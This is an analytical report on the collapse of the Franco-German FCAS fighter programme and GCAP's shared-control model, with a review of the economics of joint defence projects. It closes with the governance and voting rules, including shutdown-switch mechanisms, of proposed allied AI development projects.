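Dassault argued that a fighter needs one firm in charge, and that it should be the one that had designed a complete fighter by itself, as Dassault had with the Rafale, from the airframe to the integration of the weapons. Its chief executive, Eric Trappier, opposed what he called a "co-managed" project and insisted that Dassault could build the aircraft alone. Dassault wanted to choose the suppliers if it had to answer for the aircraft's performance, price and delivery date.

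This argument has some merit. RUSI considers France still able to develop a fighter airframe and engine, and points out that Germany has not developed and bought a fighter and its engine outside a multinational project since 1945. The Eurofighter's record also supports Dassault's warning about committees. France made much the same case before leaving the Eurofighter talks in 1985.

Airbus and the German government disagreed. They had accepted Dassault's lead on the fighter as part of an agreement that gave each country a third of the work. In their view, a lead designer could coordinate its partners but not reduce them to suppliers. Germany was paying for design experience as well as aircraft. If its engineers only built parts to French drawings, it would be less able to modify its aircraft and would have even less to offer in the next negotiation.

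German industry had political support for this position. Most of the country's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria, and Merz governs with the Bavarian CSU. RUSI adds that the troubles of German carmakers had made aerospace jobs more important.

Both arguments were sound but incomplete. One conceivable compromise would have given Dassault the final say on the design while keeping the work shares fixed. But Dassault would then have been responsible for suppliers it could not replace, and Airbus would have had to trust a competitor to judge its work fairly. The companies had criticised each other in public for years, so neither had much reason to take the risk.

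### Why they could not agree

Both governments blamed the companies. The German official spoke of a "shared assessment" that the firms would not be able to come together, and the French one regretted "the inability of the industrial partners to reach an agreement". This explanation suited Merz and Macron, who had both promised to save the project. But it is incomplete, because only governments buy fighters, and they can normally tell their suppliers to accept terms or lose the contract.

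Macron and Merz may not have been able to overrule their own sides. RUSI considers Macron politically weak, with limited influence over Dassault. Merz had more room to act, but he would have had to force costly concessions on German firms to benefit a French one. The companies' rivalry ended the project because neither leader could or would intervene against his own side.

The two air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needs a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said that Germany needed neither capability. Carrier landings require a stronger undercarriage and structure, which add weight, and the ship limits the aircraft's size. Germany would have paid for features it would never use. Merz also questioned whether his air force still needed a new fighter with a pilot.

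But this difference cannot fully explain the failure. The partners already knew about France's carrier and nuclear weapons in 2017, and they still worked together for years. The difference probably mattered more towards the end, when Germany had to decide how much to concede. A government that wants exactly the aircraft on offer will accept a smaller share of the work than one that has doubts about it.

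Each side's view of its alternatives had changed since 2017. Germany's defence budget had grown enormously. Its tank industry was growing faster than it had in decades and no longer needed the joint tank to survive, so Berlin had less reason to give way on the aircraft to protect the joint tank project. In November 2025 Germany revealed the Combat Fighter System Nucleus, which RUSI sees as a way for German firms to keep working together if FCAS failed. Dassault already had a fighter in production and said it could build the next one alone.

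RUSI thought both sides were too optimistic. France had the skills and Germany had the money, at least for the next few years, but neither had both, so on paper they were well suited to each other. Standard hold-up theory predicts a deal in such a case, so each side probably overestimated how badly the other needed the aircraft.

The quarrel over leadership was therefore the immediate cause, but it had existed since at least 2022, when the governments could still impose a compromise. The best explanation for their failure to do so in 2026 is that the alternatives had improved, or people believed they had. Germany's experience since June suggests that its own alternatives were weaker than they had looked.

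### How GCAP shares the lead

Britain, Italy and Japan chose joint design for the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) but organised it differently from the Eurofighter. BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement each own a third of a joint company, Edgewing. When they launched it in June 2025, they made the company itself the design authority for the life of the aircraft. The three governments buy through their own joint agency.

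They also divided the top posts. The agency and Edgewing both have their headquarters in Reading, in southern England. In exchange, the agency's first chief executive came from Japan and Edgewing's from Italy. They split the design work among engineering sites in Turin, Britain and Japan.

| | FCAS fighter | GCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | France, Germany, Spain | Britain, Italy, Japan |
| Main firms | Dassault for France, Airbus for Germany and Spain | BAE Systems, Leonardo, Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement |
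| Shares | A third per country, so two thirds for Airbus | A third per country and per firm |
| Design authority | Dassault as lead, with disputed powers | Edgewing, which all three firms own |
| Who places the main contract | The French procurement agency | A joint agency |
| Late 2026 | Abandoned before the companies bid to build a test aircraft | In development under a £4.6 billion contract |

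This arrangement avoids two of the problems in FCAS. No firm represents two countries, so the balance between companies matches the balance between governments. And no partner has to work under a competitor's authority, because each owns a third of the company that makes the final decisions. In FCAS, both the lead designer and the agency that placed the contracts were French, which gave the Germans some reason to worry about French control.

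Partners in a joint company can still disagree. Edgewing's engineers come from three national firms that each want the most valuable work, and we cannot tell from the firms' equal shares how Edgewing's managers settle disputes. If all three owners have to agree, Edgewing could stall as FCAS did.

Equal shares have not guaranteed equal access to technology either. In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. His complaint resembles the dispute over intellectual property in FCAS. A partner that owns a third of the company but cannot see how an important component works has to trust the other partners about what is technically possible. Crosetto was bargaining for Italian industry, so his account may be one-sided, but Italy also had good reason to want the project to look healthy, which makes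 the complaint more credible.

GCAP's partners have kept their equal shares so far and have signed a large development contract, which the FCAS partners never did. The drawbacks of equality are harder to judge. RUSI mentioned difficulties with GCAP's funding in 2026 and concerns about its pace and the partners' national priorities, though a project under a single leader can run short of money too. Three engineering sites must also cost more to run than one.

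GCAP has a source of discipline that FCAS lacked, because Japan wants to replace its ageing fighters by 2035. *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision* (Prior, 2026) describes Japan as a driving force in keeping the project on schedule. FCAS was aiming for about 2040, and a year's delay seemed less serious there. But GCAP is still young, and none of its partners has yet had to cut a promised order or refuse an export. The Eurofighter partners had also signed their development contracts before they quarrelled over the radar, and their disputes over orders came later still.

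### Germany's search for a new partner

Two days after the joint fighter project ended, Sprothen (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung sucht nach Aus von FCAS Kampfjet-Alternative* that an alliance of German companies was promoting a new aircraft led by Airbus. Eight leading companies, calling themselves Team Gen 6, urged the government to decide before the end of 2026, according to Aviation Week's *German ‘Team Gen 6’ Urges Future Fighter Decision This Year*.

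The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has ruled out a purely national fighter because he does not think German industry could manage one alone. In early November he said he expected a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026). He named two options: joining GCAP, or having Airbus develop a new aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s. According to Prior, at least €80 billion is at stake.

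Britain has been the most welcoming of the GCAP partners. On 8 October its prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Merz in Berlin and raised the possibility of Germany taking part. The German government agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision", according to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026). On 2 November Pistorius met his British counterpart, Wes Streeting, and promised to speak to Italy and Japan within two weeks. He wanted to know quickly whether all three would admit Germany and on what conditions, according to onvista's *Pistorius will schnell Klarheit über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026).

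The other partners were more reserved. Lorenzo Mariani, the head of Leonardo, had said in June that a new partner would bring cash and know-how, but *Germany welcome in GCAP, but new Leonardo boss warns about timing* (Kington, 2026) reports that he was concerned about the schedule. In mid-November the *Financial Times* reported that Crosetto had opposed an equal role for Germany at a meeting with the British and Japanese ministers and suggested making it an observer. The newspaper added that Rome and Tokyo feared a fourth partner would slow the project and take work from their firms.

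The Italian government denied opposing Germany but confirmed that it had proposed observer status. D'Urso (2026), in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*, reports the government's explanation that this would let Germany receive information immediately and so speed up full membership. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, doubts the denial because both Italy and Japan had reacted coolly to Burnham's offer. The two accounts may be compatible, since an Italian minister could sincerely support German membership later while making sure that the important work was assigned before then.

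An observer would have no part in the design or development of the aircraft. Canada already has this status. Observer status would fall well short of the German government's aviation strategy, published in the summer, which calls for Germany to lead a new fighter programme or help shape it substantially.

German officials worry about this too. In October Politico reported on an internal defence ministry paper that recommended building the fighter with Sweden and Spain and called this "more advantageous and promising" than joining GCAP. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) reports that internal government documents also warned that Germany might end up in a subordinate industrial role. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) raises the possibility that someone leaked the ministry paper to strengthen Germany's hand in the GCAP talks. It is not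 known whether Pistorius agrees with the paper.

The works council at Airbus's Manching site, where Germany assembles its Eurofighters, rejected GCAP in November. It wants a national project that foreign partners could join later. Michael Schoellhorn, the head of Airbus's defence business, told *Handelsblatt* that with GCAP Germany would have "more of a bomber" (*Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber*, 2026). Both have an obvious interest in a new project, because Airbus would probably lead it but would enter GCAP behind three established firms. Schoellhorn's point about the aircraft still deserves an answer, since Germany has just left a project partly because it did not want the aircraft its partner needed.

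### The Swedish and Spanish alternative

The Swedish company Saab designs its own fighter, the Gripen. The ministry's paper proposed a joint venture between Saab and Airbus, and suggested using the latest Gripen until the new aircraft was ready. Volker Mayer-Lay, the member of parliament who reports on the air force for Merz's party, the CDU, also favours working with Sweden and Spain and would consider including Canada, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026). The German aerospace industry association finds a partnership with Saab more plausible than GCAP, provided the two sides are equal partners.

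But Sweden has made no firm commitment. It is at an earlier stage of planning than Germany was in FCAS, and Saab says governments must decide on cooperation of this size. The partners would have to build joint structures from scratch, and the aircraft would not be ready before 2040. Germany might buy more American F-35s in the meantime, which would fit poorly with Merz's wish to show that Europe can manage without the United States.

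Experts disagree on whether the German and Swedish air forces want the same aircraft. The ministry's officials concluded that Germany, Sweden and Spain had very similar requirements. RUSI points out that Sweden has historically preferred compact aircraft that can operate from scattered sites, while Germany relies on large main bases. The published designs also differ in payload and power needs. The officials may have seen newer Swedish plans, but they were also arguing for a particular choice.

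The engine could be a bigger obstacle. RUSI notes that neither Germany nor Sweden has a ready way to develop one, and that within NATO the expertise is mainly in the United States, Britain and France. A German-Swedish fighter might depend on a supplier from a country that Germany had decided not to build an aircraft with. That supplier's government could refuse to license exports, as Germany did with the Eurofighter.

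Changing partners would not settle who leads either. Saab has designed complete fighters, so it would have as good a claim to the final say on the design as Dassault had, while Airbus would bring more money and two governments. RUSI expects German industry to insist especially hard on a major share after its experience with France, and expects Sweden to protect its own ability to design aircraft.

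### What a late entrant can obtain

A new member's terms depend heavily on when it joins. Spain joined FCAS before the first phase began and received an equal third. Britain rejoined Airbus in 1979, when the A300 was already in service, and gained more influence over future models than over the A300.

Germany would join GCAP after the partners signed the main development contract. Ulrich Schlie, a political scientist at the University of Bonn whom Prior quotes, thinks GCAP would be Germany's best option strategically but comes too late, because "important decisions have already been made". The three main firms have divided responsibility for production among themselves.

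Germany could help pay for a project that has funding difficulties, and a large German order would spread the development costs over more aircraft. Its engineers know the Eurofighter, which Britain and Italy also build. But RUSI doubts that German industry would accept less than an equal share and real influence over the requirements, and granting those terms would mean reopening agreements that took the founders years to reach.

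The founders are reluctant because Germany's entry as a fourth equal member would cut each founder's share from 33.3 to 25 per cent. Each would keep the same amount of work only if its entry made the programme a third larger. If decisions required unanimity, the founders would also need one more government's agreement, and each member's voting power on the Penrose measure would halve, from 1/4 to 1/8.

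Germany could more realistically ask for work that the partners have not yet assigned, which might include equipment for its own aircraft, weapons, accompanying drones, later upgrades and perhaps an assembly line. Germany could also seek a full vote on future versions and enough technical data to maintain and modify its fleet. These would be valuable, but they would not give German engineers the leading design role that their government refused to concede to Dassault.

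The founders also have reasons not to offer Germany too little. If Germany builds a rival with Sweden and Spain, GCAP will lose a large customer and face another competitor for exports. This threat is Germany's main leverage, though it is less convincing because the Swedish project would arrive late and lacks an engine. Germany's position also weakens while it decides, because Edgewing has had its development contract since July and has less of the design left to share out each month.

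## What comparative studies say about shared control

If Germany joins GCAP as a fourth equal partner, each founder will have less say over the aircraft but should also pay less for it. Studies comparing many joint projects give some idea of how much less, though they provide more evidence on cost than on who decides.

### What each extra partner costs

Defence economists use a rule of thumb that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft alone for a cost *C*, then *n* partners together spend *C*√*n*, and with equal shares each pays *C*/√*n*. Four partners therefore spend twice as much in total as one country would, but each pays half what it would alone. By the same rule, a fourth partner would raise GCAP's development cost by about 15 per cent and cut each founder's bill by about 13 per cent.

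The best-known British evidence is from 2001, when the National Audit Office identified in a review five joint projects for which officials had also estimated the cost of a similar national project. The last column of the table gives the officials' estimates of each joint project's total cost as a percentage of the national project's.

| Partners | Total cost under the rule | Cost to each equal partner | Official estimates of total cost |
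|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | TRACER armoured vehicle 141, Merlin helicopter 143 |
| 3 | 173 | 58 | Tornado 161, joint frigate 179 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | Eurofighter 196 |

The estimates fit the rule very closely, perhaps too closely. All five are forecasts made when the government approved each project, and nobody built the national versions. If the estimators already knew the rule, they may have used it, and the table would then show what officials believed sharing costs rather than what it actually costs. Three of the five projects later went over budget.

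A more general version of the rule replaces the square root with *n* to a power between 0 and 1. At 0, extra partners add nothing to the total cost, and at 1, no partner saves money by sharing. The five British estimates imply powers between 0.43 and 0.53. But cost estimators regard such formulas as almost impossible to calibrate, because so few joint projects have a closely matching national project to compare them with.

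A country that takes more than an equal share of a joint project saves less. Britain at first had 42.5 per cent of the Tornado programme, which divided both costs and work in proportion to orders. By the official estimate, Britain could expect to pay about 68 per cent of the cost of developing a national aircraft, compared with 54 per cent for an equal one-third share.

Partners also save less than expected from longer production runs. Consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that the unit cost of defence equipment could fall by up to 10 per cent each time output doubles, but that joint programmes achieve only about half of the usual economies of scale. If four countries order 155 aircraft each, building all 620 on one efficient line doubles output twice, which could make each aircraft 19 per cent cheaper than in a national run of 155. At half the usual rate, the saving is about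 10 per cent. The consultants' estimates came from a statistical analysis, and the auditors could find few real cases to check them against. *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, a set of RAND case studies from 1995, likewise found that partners rarely achieve the savings they predict, because they seldom divide the work rationally.

Some governments pay extra to have more say. Britain wanted 316 TRACER vehicles and the United States wanted between 1,000 and 1,500. Britain still paid half the cost of defining the project so that it would have equal influence, and it intended to pay half the cost of development too. A share in proportion to its order would have been between 17 and 24 per cent. On the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led project that became the F-35, Britain paid about 10 per cent of the cost of an early phase and expected only limited influence.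 These two cases give a rough price for influence, which the cost rule leaves out.

### Delay and slow decisions

The National Audit Office also surveyed 36 joint programmes that Britain was buying in 1999. They were running 28 months late on average, and project managers attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. Across seven programmes, governments took a combined 110 months longer than planned to approve or fund the next phase. That is more than a quarter of the delay that managers attributed to cooperation, and it is the closest these studies come to measuring slow collective decisions.

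Industrial arrangements caused another 78 months of delay across six programmes. One of these was a ship-borne missile system that Britain, France and Italy were developing through a three-nation company created for the purpose. The company had no other business and struggled to act as prime contractor, which delayed the programme by 19 months. GCAP's Edgewing is also a three-nation company created for a single project, though its owners have given it clear authority over the design.

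Cooperation had less effect on cost overruns. Managers attributed £145 million, or about 11 per cent, of a £1.3 billion overrun in development to it. The auditors wrote 2 per cent, which does not match their own figures. The effect was probably smaller because British officials expected joint development to be expensive and budgeted for it, but did not allow enough time for their partners to decide.

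The survey has limits. Project managers may find it convenient to blame foreign partners for delays, and the auditors did not survey national programmes in the same way. The Eurofighter also accounted for 74 per cent of the money Britain had approved for buying equipment jointly, so any result weighted by cost mostly reflects that one aircraft.

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the common belief that two countries can work together efficiently but that problems begin when a third joins. They found no evidence that development takes longer as the number of partners grows. Their comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave a similar result. They had few projects and poor data, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

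Their result and the Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* are mostly about different things, though they seem to conflict. *A Better Business Model* says that essentially every academic study has found substantial inefficiencies, but joint projects can waste a lot of money through duplicated factories and badly chosen suppliers without taking longer each time another country joins. A project with two partners may also be just as slow as one with four if both governments have to approve every phase.

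The main weakness of the cost studies as evidence about control is that they count partners but ignore the partners' decision rules. The A400M had seven buyers and required unanimity on cost, yet in most of these comparisons it would look the same as a project with seven buyers and one lead state.

### One dominant parent or two equal ones

Research on joint ventures between companies addresses control more directly. The management scholar Peter Killing studied 37 ventures, mostly between North American and Western European firms, and concluded that those run by one parent company tended to do better than those both parents managed together. According to the IMF (1997), participants rated 36 per cent of the ventures in his study as unsatisfactory.

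Killing judged dominance by who actually managed the venture, which was not always the majority shareholder. In one case a parent with 24 per cent of the shares was the sole manager.

His finding is suggestive, but companies do not choose their form of management at random. Shared management was most common in manufacturing ventures where one parent supplied the technology and the other knew the local market. Such ventures need both parents' knowledge and might have struggled under a single parent too. The sample was also small, and the ratings came from people with a stake in the outcome.

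Later studies did not settle which form of control works best. A review of earlier research and a pilot survey suggested that the link between dominance and good performance was weaker in developing countries. The full survey of 34 manufacturing ventures found that ventures there differed in many ways from those in developed countries. By the mid-2000s, different researchers had found the best results with a dominant parent, with shared control, with "split" control (where each parent runs different functions), and with parents that left the venture alone.

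The studies may disagree partly because many of them gave each venture a single label. *Critical Contingencies in Joint Venture Management* objects that a parent may have a lot of control over one function and little over another. At Airbus, for example, France led on the cockpit and Britain on the wings, while France and Germany shared power over the largest decisions. A researcher could reasonably have called this dominant, shared or split control.

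The MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Partner Relations in Joint Ventures* argues that a venture with a majority owner succeeds when the minority partner is willing to be passive, for example because it has contributed only money or a brand. A venture split 50-50 depends on combining different skills, so the parents have to agree on what counts as an equal contribution. In the Franco-German fighter, Dassault wanted the authority of a majority owner, but Germany was paying a third of the bill to take part in the design. If the argument is right, giving Dassault more formal power would have worked only if Germany had also been content with a smaller role.

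Governments differ from parent companies in ways that make all of this research hard to apply. A company unhappy with a venture can usually sell its share to the other parent, but a government that leaves a fighter programme still needs fighters, and it answers to voters who work in the factories.

### Governments and their firms

Moravcsik's *Armaments Among Allies* (1993) attributes the outcomes of European weapons projects between 1975 and 1985 to the interests of powerful groups within each country, such as arms manufacturers. On this view, a firm that can sell its own aircraft abroad has good reason to resist a joint one, and its government will struggle to overrule it.

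Research comparing French and British decisions on combat aircraft puts more weight on national institutions. In France, senior officials and the heads of large arms firms belonged to the same close networks, which let the firms block government decisions they disliked. In Britain, where these ties were looser, governments could push manufacturers into joint projects even when those firms lobbied for promising designs of their own.

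France's departure from the Eurofighter talks fits this account. On 2 August 1985 Émile Blanc, the head of French arms procurement, asked the defence minister, Charles Hernu, for permission to withdraw, and Hernu trusted his judgement. Blanc had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, whose family firm wanted to build its own fighter. The following year Blanc became head of Snecma, the state firm that made French fighter engines.

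But Dassault also had commercial reasons to work alone. Between 1960 and 1995 it exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built, or 60 per cent. The three joint combat aircraft in which Britain took part, the Jaguar, Tornado and Eurofighter, won 387 export orders, 26 per cent of the total. Even a government with no ties to Dassault might have hesitated to give up that business. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of French institutions from that of one unusually successful exporter.

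Both explanations would have predicted trouble for the fighter that Macron and Merz abandoned in 2026, since Dassault still had influence in Paris and its own aircraft to sell. They also suggest that a study of control should not treat "France" as a single partner. The president, the procurement agency or the company may hold a French veto, and a concession from one may not bind the others.

Mensah has since applied Moravcsik's ideas to European and American rules that favour domestic suppliers. He argues that governments use these rules to manage their dependence on others rather than seriously pursue self-sufficiency. If so, governments will continue to share projects while each tries to keep the most sensitive work at home, much as Germany is now doing in its search for a fighter partner.

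### Whether Airbus was worth the money

Economists have studied Airbus mainly as an investment of public money. Damien Neven and Paul Seabright estimated in 1995 that Airbus would probably earn the governments a comfortable return. They used a simulation because reliable accounts did not exist. In such simulations, economists set the costs and demand in a market model so that it reproduces known figures, then change the model, for example by removing Airbus. *Airbus versus Boeing revisited*, a later study of wide-body airliners, contrasts its use of market data with these earlier simulations.

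As Seabright recalled in *National and European Champions* (2005), the simulation also suggested that most of Europe's gain came out of Boeing's profits. Passengers and airlines gained only modestly. Competition lowered prices, but each manufacturer built fewer aircraft and so had higher costs, and McDonnell Douglas grew weaker.

This is decent evidence that the public investment paid off, but little evidence about the effect of shared control, because the model compares Airbus with a world without Airbus. Judging that effect would require comparing Airbus with a similar company under one government or one owner, and no such company existed in Europe.

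Seabright's later argument about political sponsorship is more relevant. He argued that politicians are much worse than private executives at ending failed projects, because closing a project loses votes and angers the people who benefit from it. He found no rigorous evidence that politicians choose worse projects. Ending failures matters in most industries. In one study he cites, half of the growth in British manufacturing's labour productivity between 1980 and 1992 came from productive plants replacing unproductive ones. He returned to the subject in *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011).

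He considers aircraft an exception. They require heavy early spending, but the cost of each plane also falls a great deal as output grows, and customers' needs are fairly simple to describe. Persistence therefore matters more than flexibility, and open-ended funding can help. Private investors might well have given up on Airbus in 1974, when it had 19 firm orders.

Shared sponsorship can make a project even harder to stop, because the governments press each other not to withdraw. This pressure helped Airbus through its early years and probably helped the A400M survive its crisis. If a project deserved to fail, the same reluctance to withdraw would be expensive.

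Seabright also had doubts about how Airbus was run, writing in 2005 that the Franco-German quarrel over the nationality of its chief executive did not inspire confidence. The A380 crisis came a year later. IESE (2011), a business school, went further and linked the paired French and German chief executives to Airbus's damaged reputation. It did not compare EADS with similar companies under a single chief, so the link is plausible but rests on one case.

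### The projects missing from the figures

Every comparison of joint projects depends on which ones the researchers can observe. The National Audit Office's survey covered programmes still running in January 1999. Britain and its partners had earlier planned a NATO frigate and a short-range air-to-air missile, but did not set aside time to agree on detailed requirements for either. Both collaborations collapsed when serious differences emerged, so the survey's average delay excludes them. Projects that never reached a first agreement leave even less of a record.

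These gaps make sharing look better than it is. The kind of project that states choose to share creates a bias in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. The auditors attribute Britain's long history of joint aircraft programmes to the risk of buying small numbers of expensive, technically advanced aircraft. Such projects tend to run late under any management. If governments also invite more partners to more ambitious projects, the number of partners will appear to cause delays that come from the technology.

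Histories of Airbus face a similar problem, because people study the company partly for its success. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* compares Airbus with European ventures that failed, including Concorde and the computer alliance Unidata. It credits Airbus's success partly to Roger Béteille, an early leader who made English the working language and would not choose equipment merely because it was European. His role suggests that two consortia with the same shares and votes could perform differently depending on whom the partners put in charge.

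The missing projects that matter most to the study of control are those that deadlocked. A consortium dominated by two members, or by none, can still deliver an aircraft whose cost and delay researchers can measure, but a deadlocked one often delivers nothing. The Franco-German fighter has no delivery date to compare with the Eurofighter's, so a study of finished aircraft would leave out the clearest failure of shared control in this field.

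## Proposals for allied AI projects and who would control them

Three published plans describe in some detail how allied states could build advanced AI together. Two cite Airbus as a precedent, and the third is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The plans differ most on the role of the United States, which the first two would leave out and the third would give a majority of the votes.

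*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) calls for middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan to combine their national AI efforts in one company that would build "frontier" models, which are about as capable as the best in the world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo led from Oxford, makes a similar case for a research partnership. Forethought published the third plan, the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

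| | Airbus for AI | Blueprint | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers, starting with a few labs | Mid-sized economies outside the United States and China | The United States and eight allies, then others that buy shares |
| Money | National AI budgets, public equity and promised purchases | Funds, computing, data or staff, in varying amounts | Founders invest in proportion to their shares |
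| Votes | No rule | No rule | By shares, with 52 per cent for the United States |
| Sites | At least one national lab or firm per member | A few core facilities, fewer than the members | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding states |
| Work | A joint core model, which members adapt and run | By comparative advantage | One or more AI companies under contract |

### A company without national quotas

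Under the plan by Tan and colleagues, each country would nominate a "national entity", which could be a firm such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a regional group. The entities would share the work of pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. They would sell access to the resulting model through one joint service. Each entity would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly their own Airbus aircraft.

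The company would start with "four labs, not twenty", and the first trial could be even smaller. A team of ten could build a basic product in three months from existing open models, using about $150,000 worth of computing. The trial would test whether the labs can work together, but not whether they can reach the frontier.

The plan rules out permanent national quotas. Members would take on different tasks as their abilities changed, so a lab that fell behind in pre-training might move to testing or fine-tuning. This is the opposite of *juste retour* and would avoid the Eurofighter's rigid division of work. But the plan does not specify who would have the authority to take work away from a lab whose government is paying for it. It also leaves open whether the company should be a merger, a cooperative or a loose federation. Managers of a merged company could move the work themselves, while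 a lab in a federation could probably refuse.

Tan and colleagues recognize the danger of political interference. They want managers to make decisions on commercial grounds, and they want milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails. The milestones and closure plan address an argument by Paul Seabright, who commented on the paper, that politicians are bad at ending failed projects. They would work better if the plan also specified whose vote could close the company.

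### A partnership with a few core sites

The Blueprint starts with how far behind the middle powers are. By its count, the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1.08 million Nvidia H100s in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, about a fourteenth as many. It projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

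Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose fewer core facilities than members, because researchers need to work alongside enough others and because chips perform somewhat better in one place. Some members would host no core site, but would get rights to use the models in return for their contributions. One option, based on the physics laboratory CERN, is to scale these rights to what each member contributes. Members would then get their fair return in access to the models rather than in jobs, which would leave managers freer to choose the best site.

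Appointed leaders would make day-to-day decisions, overseen by member states. This is meant to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back other joint projects. But the memo deliberately leaves the rules to the founders, so a partnership could have every feature it recommends and still require unanimity for the budget. The A400M's buyers also promised not to interfere with the company, but they could change the contract only if they all agreed. A member without a core site would depend especially on its vote, since it could not use a facility on its territory as leverage.

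### What 52 per cent of the shares would control

MacAskill's plan is the only one of the three with a voting rule. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without its permission.

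The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that respect the project's limits on training. The remaining 23 per cent would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include when to release a model and what goals and limits to build into it. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix adds several more, such as the choice of AI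 company and changes to the treaty. Neither list includes the budget or the appointment of the project's head.

If every share counts towards the total, the two-thirds rule is hard to meet. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, just above the 66.7 per cent they need. The plan does not divide the allies' 15 per cent, but with equal shares each would have about 1.9 per cent. The United States and five allies would then have 61.4 per cent and need another 5.3 percentage points from the remaining allies or other countries.

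The result changes if shares without votes are left out of the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, only 77 of the 100 shares could carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. The count of founders would then be the only remaining check.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Further shares the US needs for two thirds |
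|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 set aside for well-behaved countries | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 on sale | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' 67 only | 77.6% | None |

The plan's summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, which suggests that MacAskill had the first row in mind. The draft treaty is less clear, because it requires two thirds of the "vote share", makes vote share proportional to equity and denies companies a vote, but does not define the total. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, while non-members get a share of the profits. The 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing therefore probably carries no votes unless those countries join.

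If only voting shares count, the project would start in the last row, before anyone outside the founding group had bought in. The American share would fall below two thirds only after other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 shares on sale. Sales to companies would not directly change the American share, but would leave fewer shares for countries to buy.

The draft treaty also omits the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Read literally, the draft could let the United States alone amend the treaty or change the rule meant to stop the AI from being loyal to a single country. This looks like an oversight in a text that MacAskill expects to be wrong in many details. Missing it would still be serious for the allies, because the six-founder requirement protects them in every row of the table.

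With that count in place, the United States needs five of its eight allies for any major decision, and any four allies can block one. Nothing can pass without the United States, since all other shareholders together have at most 48 per cent. If the United States already has two thirds of the votes, its voting power on major decisions is about 36 per cent on the Penrose measure, compared with 14 per cent for each ally. On ordinary decisions, the United States has 100 per cent and each ally has zero.

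Whether this is a good bargain for the allies depends partly on what they pay. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. For a project of that size, the United States would invest $520 billion and the eight allies a combined $150 billion, so the allies would get a joint veto over the decisions that matter most to them for less than a third of what the United States pays.

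MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these terms to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own "Airbus for AGI". A company like the one Tan and colleagues propose would thus give the allies bargaining power even if they preferred to join the Americans.

The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes some precedent for this in Intelsat, which the United States dominated at first before other countries gained power. But according to a separate note in the Forethought series, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If so, the allies would negotiate the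 permanent terms with a partner that had run such a project for up to five years.

### Shutdown switches and divided models

Voting rules protect the allies only if the United States obeys them. MacAskill worries that the country might seize the data centres once they have produced AGI. He proposes two physical safeguards, which appear in the main text of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

The first is a set of shutdown switches in the data centres, to which the leaders of all the founding members would have access. The plan does not specify whether one government could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop a project that the other eight wanted to continue, or threaten to do so to demand better terms, which would be a very direct form of hold-up. Every ally would also have a veto over the ordinary decisions that MacAskill wants to leave to the United States.

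Bostrom, also a philosopher, describes a way to set how many governments are needed to keep the project running. Each country holds a cryptographic key, which it uses to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres run only while they receive enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of six messages, any four countries could halt the project by withholding theirs. With a minimum of four, halting it would take six countries.

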